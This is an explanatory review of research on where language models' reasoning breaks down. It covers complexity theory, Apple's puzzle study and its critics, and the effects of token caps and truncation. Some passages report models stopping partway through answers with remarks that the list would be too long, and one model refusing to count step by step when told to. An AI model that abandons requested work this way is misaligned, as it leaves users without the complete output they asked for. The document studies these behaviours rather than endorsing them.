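With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, the model was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101, or about 80 to 90 per item, but solved only about 75% of the larger majority problems.

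When GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings of bits were equal, two of three BAPO-easy problems, its token use levelled off as the inputs got longer, while accuracy remained nearly perfect. A tendency to write more about longer problems, whether or not they require it, therefore doesn't by itself explain the growth in token use on the hard problems. The third easy problem, finding the last even number in a list, fits less well. Token use was low but kept rising, possibly because real models locate positions less reliably than the theory assumes.

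Tomlinson and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 visible words. On triplet matching and reachability at size 101, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words made it nearly perfect. So a fixed budget that works for small problems can fail on larger ones, as the theory predicts. The internal reasoning also seems to have been longer than necessary.

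Majority did not work in this format. Counting bit by bit needs only easy steps, but GPT-5.2 often refused to do it when told to, or jumped to a wrong total.

### Shallow problems that carry a lot of information

Circuit depth and BAPO difficulty can point in opposite directions. The table compares them on five tasks.

| Task | Circuit depth as the input grows | BAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones | constant | easy, 1-bit summary |
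| Largest number in a list | constant | easy, one token |
| Majority | constant, a single majority gate | hard |
| Tracking five shuffled cups | grows, if the conjecture is right | easy, 7-bit summary |
| Reachability | grows, on a similar conjecture | hard |

The cups have only 120 possible orders, so 7 bits are enough to record any of them. However long the list is, a BAPO can put the combined effect of its first part in the summary, because the theory doesn't limit the computation used to make a summary. A circuit needs only one gate to compute majority, but a BAPO's summary has to hold a count, which takes more bits as the row gets longer.

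A performance cliff on majority, or on counting the ones in a mixed row, is therefore poor evidence that a model ran out of serial depth. The model may instead have been unable to bring enough information together in one place. The theorem does not apply directly to Dai and Fan's rows of identical letters, because a BAPO knows the position of every token and could get the count from the position of the last letter. Real models still lose count, which suggests that they have only imprecise access to positions.

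### When depth and length set the same threshold

Suppose a problem has more dependent steps than a model can handle in one forward pass, so the model writes each step down, using 20 tokens per step. It will reach an 8,192-token cap after about 400 steps. If the problem has more steps than that, the model fails both because the problem is too deep and because the reply is too long. Raising the cap would move the cliff, but it would not show that depth was irrelevant, because depth made the long reply necessary.

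Replacing the chain of thought with filler of the same length is more informative. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let the network compute at more positions in parallel, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next because their content is fixed in advance. He et al. proved that on sufficiently serial tasks, a model given filler instead of a chain of thought can do no better than a shallow circuit, however it was trained. If a model does equally well with filler, it did not need the chain for serial depth.

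He and colleagues also removed the reasoning chains of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. Sentence order could be unimportant because the finished chain already states the answer somewhere. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to depth. Some of it may be because the models learned to answer from a chain and do badly without one.

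### What models manage without a chain of thought

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many dependent steps models can do in a single pass. The prompt describes a star-shaped network, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central node, and names the end of one branch. The model must immediately name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so it has to trace the right one.

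OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven steps. GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning on the task, and a tiny transformer trained from scratch reached three. A model was counted as reaching a given depth if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, so the depth at which these models are mostly right may be lower.

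This limit seems to come largely from the difficulty of discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer, rather than from the architecture. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. In their own experiments, models trained only on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some with eight. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

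The limit is lower when each step requires recalling a fact. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which some person died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions with two linked facts and 34% of those with three. Its reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that showed reasoning as wrong. With four linked facts, every model was at or near chance. Yet when the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts and repeated the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question with two or three linked facts correctly and more than 75% of those with four. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because the number of linked facts was the same.

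Inserting filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-link questions from 46% to 60%. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt reported a smaller gain for Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%. Since filler adds no serial depth, something else must have limited these models on at least some of the questions.

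Newer models may go further, because these abilities have improved quickly. GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of the two-link questions. If the depth of commercial models has grown as slowly as that of open-weight ones, most of the improvement came from models using their layers better.

### Why the theorems don't locate a threshold

These theorems describe what happens once inputs are long enough, and how long that is depends on the network. A constant-depth circuit must eventually fail on a sufficiently serial problem, but that might happen at 50 items or at 50 million. He and colleagues had to train networks to find where theirs collapsed.

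The majority tests show how large the gap can be. In a row of 101 bits, the first part can contain anywhere from 0 to 100 ones, and 7 bits are enough to record that number. A BAPO with a 7-bit summary could therefore solve, without writing any reasoning, every majority problem that Tomlinson and colleagues used. With a summary of that size and one looked-up token per step, their proof shows only that a BAPO needs at least about one reasoning token for every 65,000 bits of input. GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on rows of at most 101 bits. Either it could pass on less than 7 bits of information, or it had never learned to use the capacity it had, and the theorem can't distinguish between the two.

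## Puzzles with long answers: the Apple study and its critics

Complexity theory cannot predict the size at which a particular model will start to fail, so researchers have to measure it. The best-known measurements are from a June 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes. They concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. Critics replied that the answers were too long to write out and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later revised the study to respond to these criticisms.

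### The four puzzles

| Puzzle | Size N | Goal | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | move the stack to the third peg | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | swap a row of red and a row of blue checkers with one empty space between them | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | pairs of an actor and an agent | get everyone across in a small boat | roughly proportional to N |
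| Blocks World | blocks | merge two stacks into one in a given order | roughly proportional to N |

In Checker Jumping, a piece may slide forward into the empty space or jump over one piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three actor-agent pairs, and three when there were more.

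The models had to write out a complete list of moves. A simulator then carried out the moves and accepted the list if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

Most of the experiments compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" turned on against the same model with it off, and DeepSeek R1 against DeepSeek V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. For some tests of accuracy, Shojaee and colleagues added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. All of these models came out in early 2025 or earlier.

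The Apple researchers analysed 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, enough to locate a steep drop but not to show that a model never succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in ten would score zero on 25 attempts about 7% of the time. The researchers also excluded replies that did not follow the requested format, and did not report how many. If a model wrote part of the list of moves and explained that the rest followed the same pattern, its reply might have been counted as a failure or excluded.

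### What Shojaee and colleagues found

On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, although the reasoning models could handle somewhat larger puzzles before this happened.

In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They broke down on much shorter solutions in other puzzles, at 24 moves in Checker Jumping (four checkers of each colour) and 11 moves in River Crossing (three pairs). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing, typically making its first illegal move around move 4. The number of moves therefore can't be the only thing that determines where a model fails.

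As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning tokens, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write fewer, even though most runs were far below the token limit. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues saw the decline as a limit on how far reasoning can scale. A hard token limit would not produce this pattern, because token use should then rise until it reaches the limit. But the decline may also occur because a model that has learned the method for Tower of Hanoi writes the moves for a large puzzle directly in its answer, without first working through them in its reasoning. It would then use fewer reasoning tokens while still attempting the puzzle.

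The Apple researchers also looked at the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, the right solution tended to come late, after several failed attempts. On Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, the reasoning contained almost no correct solutions, so the errors were not just slips in copying a correct solution from the reasoning into the answer.

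Finally, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers had expected an improvement, since finding a solution should take more work than following instructions.

For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the lack of a method did not cause the models to fail. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret. The algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries each legal move, continues from there, and goes back if it gets stuck. A model following it is not given the correct next move, so it must still explore dead ends and remember where to return.

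### How many disks fit in 64,000 tokens?

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. But Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* that the comment also identified real problems with the study, so its arguments are worth checking one by one.

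One argument concerns the token limit. Lawsen used OpenAI's tokenizer to estimate that a move in Apple's format, such as "[1, 0, 2]", takes about 10 tokens. A full answer for N disks then takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens, plus a little for formatting. Lawsen concluded that a budget of 64,000 tokens allows 12 to 13 disks. The exact maximum is 12, as the table shows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
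|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | none |

An earlier version of the comment gave a much lower limit. Apple's prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Lawsen took this to mean that models rewrote the list after every move, which would make token use grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens would run out at 6 or 7 disks, very close to where the models failed. Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles models go straight to the final list, and Lawsen corrected the estimate.

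The correction greatly weakens the argument. With 8 disks, a model could write the whole solution 25 times before running out of tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before reaching 9 disks, well below the token limit.

The arithmetic does show that puzzles with 13 or more disks were impossible under Apple's rules, whatever the model's ability. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from the revised version. Their main finding still holds, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles.

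### Models that stop to save space

After the correction, Lawsen relied on a weaker version of the argument, that models stop before the end of the list even when they could write it all. The evidence was a reply that a Twitter user got when repeating the experiment. It contained part of a Tower of Hanoi solution, followed by a statement that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

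In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in six models, using 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks. They set each model's output limit as high as its provider allowed. They then used other language models to search the reasoning for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out.

Such remarks accompanied 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's. These two reasoning models were central to the Apple study, and Lawsen's explanation fits them better than a single quoted reply would suggest. The share was lower for the other models: 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The classification is rough, however. Compared with the consensus of human readers on 50 samples, it missed a fifth of the remarks and flagged about a fifth of the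 samples that had none.

A remark about length doesn't prove that the model would have succeeded without a length constraint, and the success rates of different models suggest that it often would have failed.

| Disks | Moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 96% | 80% | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% | 82% | 52% | 83% |
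| 8 | 255 | 41% | 55% | 22% | 61% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 16% | 3% | 22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs seldom cited the length of the answer as the problem, yet its accuracy fell below 50% at a puzzle size only about half a disk larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs almost never cited length, and it performed worse than both Claude models.

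Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks. On puzzles with 7 disks, the share of replies with such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more success in 30 attempts. If stopping early had been the main obstacle, nearly halving it should have raised accuracy more. A larger model might respond differently.

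The solutions to the largest puzzles may indeed have been too long for the models to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues used a wordier format, "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg B", which they estimate takes about 25 tokens per move for Claude models. At that rate, a 12-disk solution would need more than 102,000 tokens, but both Claude models were limited to 64,000. Yet they describe every puzzle as within the models' limits and report a 2% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks. These figures can't all be right. Some of the success rates, such as 98%, are also impossible with 30 attempts, so the table is best read as approximate.

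### What an early first error shows

Shojaee and colleagues' main answer to the argument about length is that models go wrong long before the end of the list of moves. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. With 8 disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the revised paper gives both figures).

This rules out truncation in those runs. A truncated reply should be correct up to the cut, and a model that makes an illegal move at move 100 has not yet run out of space. The argument is weaker against early stopping. The simulator recorded what kind of mistake ended each attempt, but Shojaee and colleagues do not report how many lists contained an illegal move and how many just stopped.

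An early error also does not show that reasoning collapsed, because a small, constant error rate would produce one too. If every move has the same chance of being right, p, the first error in a long list comes on average at move 1/(1 − p). An average of 100 implies p = 0.99. A model that accurate would almost never finish 1,023 moves, and most of its first errors would come in the first tenth of the list, as Shojaee and colleagues observed. A first error "10% of the way through" therefore reflects the length of the list as much as the model's accuracy.

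However, the results do not fit a constant error rate. With p = 0.99, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. On failed 8-disk puzzles, the first error would come on average at about move 79, later than the reported 40 or 50. With a constant rate, the first error would also come at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that models apply their methods inconsistently. If the figures are averages over 25 runs, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

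The success rates from Igbinedion and colleagues support the same conclusion. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely stopped because of length, they imply about 2.3 errors per thousand moves at 5 disks, 5.9 at 8 and 3.4 at 10. The model seems more likely to make an error on each move in larger puzzles, at least up to 8 disks, although moving a disk is no harder in itself. Even so, the overall decline is close to what a constant error rate would produce as it compounds over more moves. At a constant rate, success would fall from 90% to 10% over about four and a half disks, and for all four models in the table it did so over roughly four to five.

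So accumulated errors explain much of the cliff, but errors also become more frequent as the puzzle grows. The cause could be the longer text, the larger number of disks to track, or a change in method. Raju and Netrapalli's noise model is one way to explain the rising error rate without assuming that reasoning fails.

### Temperature zero

Another objection was that the models failed because they choose tokens partly at random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most probable. At the temperature of 1 that Apple used, a model that puts 99.9% of its probability on the right token will still pick a wrong one about once in a thousand tokens, which could spoil an answer thousands of tokens long.

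Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. It did no better. On Tower of Hanoi, it failed at 8 disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and failed completely only at 9. On Blocks World, it failed at 4 blocks, whereas with sampling it had solved 44.1% of the puzzles of that size.

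The test shows less than it seems to, because temperature zero removes only the randomness in choosing a token. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the model will choose it every time, and these errors can still accumulate.

Apple's puzzles also pose a statistical problem because each size has only one version, with the same starting position and prompt. At temperature zero, a model should give nearly the same reply every time, so 25 runs provide little more information than one. A model that succeeds 18% of the time at 8 disks would usually fail a single attempt, so one failure there does not show that random sampling "delays" the collapse, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest. A better test would use many versions of each puzzle, for example with different labels on the disks and pegs.

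### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The critics were right about some of the River Crossing puzzles. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and marked every answer to them as wrong. Lawsen adds that models were penalised for correctly recognising that the task was impossible, but the comment gives no examples of models doing so.

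In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This is an indirect way of saying that the removed puzzles had no solution. Still, they are right that the removed puzzles don't affect the main result, since most models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

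In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles, running each one ten times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They state that a boat for four or more people can carry any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs, or three pairs with a boat for two and five with a boat for three.

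Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs, though most of Apple's models had started to fail at three. It struggled with four pairs, and especially with five, when the boat held three. But when the boat held four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings.

With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, so no move can break the rules. For 100 pairs, this takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 crossings. With three seats, pairs have to split up, and a move that looks harmless can lead to a dead end several moves later.

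This comparison is more informative than the original River Crossing results. The short answer was harder to produce than the long one, so output length can't explain the failures with four and five pairs, and a long series of steps doesn't explain them either. The hard puzzles all require the model to search for a solution instead of repeating a pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues instead suspect that the models failed early on River Crossing because they had seen few examples of larger versions of the puzzle in training. They point out that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possible move sequences than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, so the search should be easier. But the number of possible sequences matters only to a solver who has to search, and anyone who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search. Rarity in the training data also fits poorly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's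 results, since examples with 100 pairs are presumably much rarer than examples with four or five.

Lawsen similarly argues that Tower of Hanoi requires many moves but almost no thought about each one, whereas finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is a hard search problem. As Lawsen quotes the Blocks World prompt, models were told to find the minimum sequence of moves, even though the simulator accepted longer ones. A model that followed the instruction would have been solving a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

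### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution, instead of listing every move themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rates and says in a footnote that there were too few trials for a strong statistical result.

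More trials are unlikely to overturn this result, because the standard program for Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. But the test is weak because the program is the same for 3 disks as for 15, so asking for it removes the difficulty that the experiment was meant to vary. A correct program shows that the model has learned the algorithm, or at least memorized it, but not that it can carry out the algorithm for 255 moves without a mistake.

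The Lua test does help explain why supplying the algorithm didn't improve performance in Apple's study. If models can already produce the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, putting it in the prompt adds no information, so there is no reason to expect better results. Both experiments, though often cited against each other, suggest that the difficulty lies in executing the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of code on principle. They argue that programs for all four puzzles were probably in the models' training data, so letting a model run one would not show whether it understands the problem. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which a student gets the right answer by using software to integrate, when the teacher wanted to know whether the student could do it.

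This is a reasonable way to test unaided execution, but it limits what the test can show. A student who explains a method correctly and then makes a slip on line 200 may still understand it. Shojaee and colleagues define success as carrying out every step exactly, then describe failure as a limit on "generalizable reasoning". Lawsen counts knowing the method as reasoning and dismisses the rest as typing. Much of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning, and more puzzle results would not settle that.

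Lawsen's view is too generous in one respect. Keeping track of the disks over hundreds of moves is more than typing, because each move must fit the current position. That tracking may be what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long procedure. The Lua test also covers only Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with the best-known solution. Lawsen did not test a River Crossing program, which would have to search for an answer or contain a strategy that the model had worked out itself.

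### Newer models on the same puzzles

The thresholds in the Apple study are for models from early 2025. Later models have done better, though progress looks slow when measured in disks. Igbinedion and colleagues found that the size at which half the attempts succeed rose from about 7.7 disks for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year. This increase corresponds to roughly 50% more moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, had trouble at around 8 disks even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time.

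The most recent comparison, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, covers three of Apple's four puzzles, omitting Blocks World. It tests six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all from 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to write out full solutions, and a program checked every move. The paper reports difficulty in levels from 1 to 6 but doesn't give the number of disks or pairs at each level, so its results cannot be converted into thresholds like Apple's.

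On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved levels 1 and 2, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it had the best overall score across the study's nine puzzles. It also got furthest on Checker Jumping, where several other models broke down as early as level 2. On River Crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable.

The order of the models therefore depends on the puzzle, which would be strange if each model had a single limit on how many steps it could manage. But the study can't show why the models failed. The token budget stayed the same as the puzzles grew, and the study counted a model as having "collapsed" if it produced no complete, readable solution within that budget. That label would cover both a model that ran out of tokens and one that stopped early.

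## Changing the output budget and the form of the answer

The Apple study and its critics disagreed about whether models fail to solve large puzzles or only fail to write out the solutions. An experimenter can investigate this by keeping the problem the same while raising the token cap, asking for a different kind of answer or letting the model call tools.

### How a token cap can create a cliff

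Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found a clear case of truncation while testing whether models can apply familiar logic under an unfamiliar name. In the prompt, they defined a logical operator by listing its result for every combination of true and false inputs, then asked for the value of a chain such as (A ZENT B) ZENT C. ZENT was an invented name for XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

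With replies capped at 256 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 98% of five-step chains right when the prompt called the operator XOR, but only 44% when it called the same operator ZENT. When Rao and colleagues raised the cap to 2,048 tokens, the ZENT score rose to 100%. GPT-4o wrote more about the unfamiliar operator, averaging 357 tokens against 187 for XOR, and the lower cap had cut most of the ZENT replies short.

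The ZENT replies were similar in length, with a standard deviation of 35 tokens. If their lengths followed a normal distribution, a cap of 300 tokens would cut off about 95% of them and a cap of 400 only about 11%. Similarly, if the cap stays fixed and a typical reply is already nearly that long, a slightly larger problem can push almost every reply over it. Accuracy then falls steeply even if the model reasons as well as before.

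*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates replies that finish from replies that hit the cap. If r is the share cut off, a is the accuracy of finished replies and c is the accuracy of cut-off ones, then

accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × c = a − r × (a − c)

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 512-token cap gave a = 99.0% and c = 31.8%. The value of c is above zero because grading software can sometimes recover an answer from an unfinished reply.

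The product r × (a − c) estimates how much accuracy the cap cost. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) flags any result where this estimate is at least 4 percentage points. On one group of tests, the cap cut off 95.7% of the replies by Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, and the gap in accuracy was 31 points, so truncation could explain a loss of up to 30 points. With a cap of 24,287 tokens, only 8.1% of replies were cut off and the estimate fell to about 2 points. The estimate is best read as an upper bound, because models tend to write their longest replies to hard problems, which they would often have failed anyway.

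Tight caps on output length hurt reasoning models most. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 6,800 tokens per reply, and capping its replies at 1,024 tokens lowered its accuracy from 69.5% to 44.3%. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens. Comparing the two models under the 1,024-token cap would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in their arithmetic.

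### When a larger budget changes nothing

Raising the output limit made no such difference in a study by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained copies of small models to reason at different lengths and tested them on the same problems. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The copies that wrote most might have been running into the 32,000-token limit, so Nohara and colleagues repeated the test on one model family with a limit of 64,000, and the decline remained. The study compared differently trained models rather than problems of different sizes, but the test for truncation works the same way.

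The two results are compatible because raising a cap can help only those replies that would naturally end between the old cap and the new one. Nearly all of GPT-4o's replies about ZENT would have ended between 256 and 2,048 tokens. In the study by Nohara and colleagues, most replies that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, so the share of truncated replies hardly changed.

An experimenter who raises the cap therefore needs to look at truncation as well as accuracy.

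| Share of replies cut off | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | the old cap caused failures |
| falls | stays the same | most of the cut-off replies would have been wrong anyway |
| stays high | stays the same | replies run past both caps, so their eventual answers remain unknown |
| is near zero at both caps | stays the same | the cap did not matter |

Nohara and colleagues also sampled each problem 16 or 64 times. As the average length grew, the most common answer became correct on more problems, but individual replies scattered more widely around it. This suggests that inconsistency caused much of the decline. But replies that never reached an answer may also have added to the measured scatter.

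To distinguish the cases in the table, experimenters must log the length of each reply and the reason it ended. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also recommends counting reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately. It compares results on the same questions under different caps, which is more informative than comparing averages. In one experiment, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one correct answer wrong. The average reply grew by only 2.9 tokens, so the model was already finishing almost all of its replies under the 1,024-token cap.

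The log should cover every problem size, because truncation isn't always worst on the largest problems. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) had GPT-5 add binary numbers with reasoning turned on. The output cap cut off between 3% and 25% of replies, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers, and mostly at intermediate lengths. Leaving those replies out would raise normalised accuracy by as much as 0.58 at some lengths, but it would probably overstate the model's ability, since the additions it finished may have been easier.

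An output limit that suits one set of problems may be too low for another. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates below 1% on the MATH-500 competition problems but up to 11% on the harder AIME problems. Similarly, a limit chosen by testing small puzzles could cut off answers to large ones and give misleading results.

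### Losing the place in a long answer

A model can also fail to write out an answer that fits within its output limit. *Instruction Capacity* tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by asking it to copy out random nouns in lines of ten while applying a list of rules, such as replacing "lake" with "stone". The experiment excluded tasks whose correct answer would have exceeded the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. It found that the odds of losing the text grow roughly as the text's length to the power 3.5.

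GPT-4o mini lost the text in 995 of 2,958 replies. It skipped, merged or added lines so that the rest no longer lined up, or it stopped before the end. The fitted formula for the odds of this is

ln(odds) = −20 + 2.4 × log₂(v/20) + 12.25 × d^0.71

where v is the number of words in the text and d is the share of them that the model must replace. According to the formula, half of the replies lose the text at about 190 words if every word needs replacing. If one word in four needs replacing, this happens at about 1,700 words, and if one in sixteen does, at about 3,900.

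This decline is much sharper than a constant error rate would produce. If the model had the same chance of losing its place on every line, the text would have to become about 22 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%. In the fitted formula, it has to become only about 3.6 times longer. Where the failures occurred indicates that the risk rises as the model gets further into its answer. The total length of the text seemed to add little further risk, although the statistical test was borderline.

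A longer list of rules did not in itself make the model more likely to lose its place in the text, but each doubling of the list cut the odds that an individual replacement was correct by about a third. Losing the place and choosing the wrong word therefore seem to be separate kinds of failure. A benchmark that counts only perfect replies would not distinguish them.

The model may keep its place by matching the last few words it wrote with the same words in the input. Each replacement would break the match, which would explain why dense replacements hurt performance so much. The experiment did not test this mechanism. It also can't fully separate the effects of long output and long input, since a longer text gives the model more to read as well as more to write. It covers only one older model, which had to answer without written reasoning.

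### Why models stop early

*LongProc* (2025) tested 23 models on tasks that require long, structured answers. All of them struggled with answers of 8,000 tokens, even those that did well at finding information in a long input. Performance declined less in larger models as the answers got longer.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave models the same writing task five times and measured how much the length of the replies varied. For a story in 100 sections, with a target of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 176. Truncation can't explain why GPT-4o mini stopped, because 959 words take up only a small part of its output limit. Models often ended after a few sections, sometimes with a polite closing remark, or jumped from an early section to the last one. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do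 better.

The habit may come from training. *LongWriter*, a 2024 study by Bai and colleagues, attributed it to a shortage of long replies in the examples developers use for fine-tuning. Some of the results from He, Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. LongWriter-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on long texts, wrote 6,320 words on the story task, while the standard model wrote 350. But the extra training did not make its long output reliable. When each section had to be working code, LongWriter-8B scored 33% and the standard model 92%.

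He, Yang and colleagues also intervened while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, was writing. Their program prevented the model from producing its end marker before the last section, blocked closing remarks, and made the next heading much more likely once a section was long enough. The average story grew from 445 words to 15,651. Accuracy on the code task was 100%, compared with 99.8% for the unmodified model.

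The small model was therefore able to write far more than it normally did. But the program also kept track of which section came next, so the model was relieved of that task as well as kept from stopping. Separate functions in a code library depend less on one another than moves in Tower of Hanoi do. Blocking the end marker would make a model continue after an illegal move, but would not correct the move.

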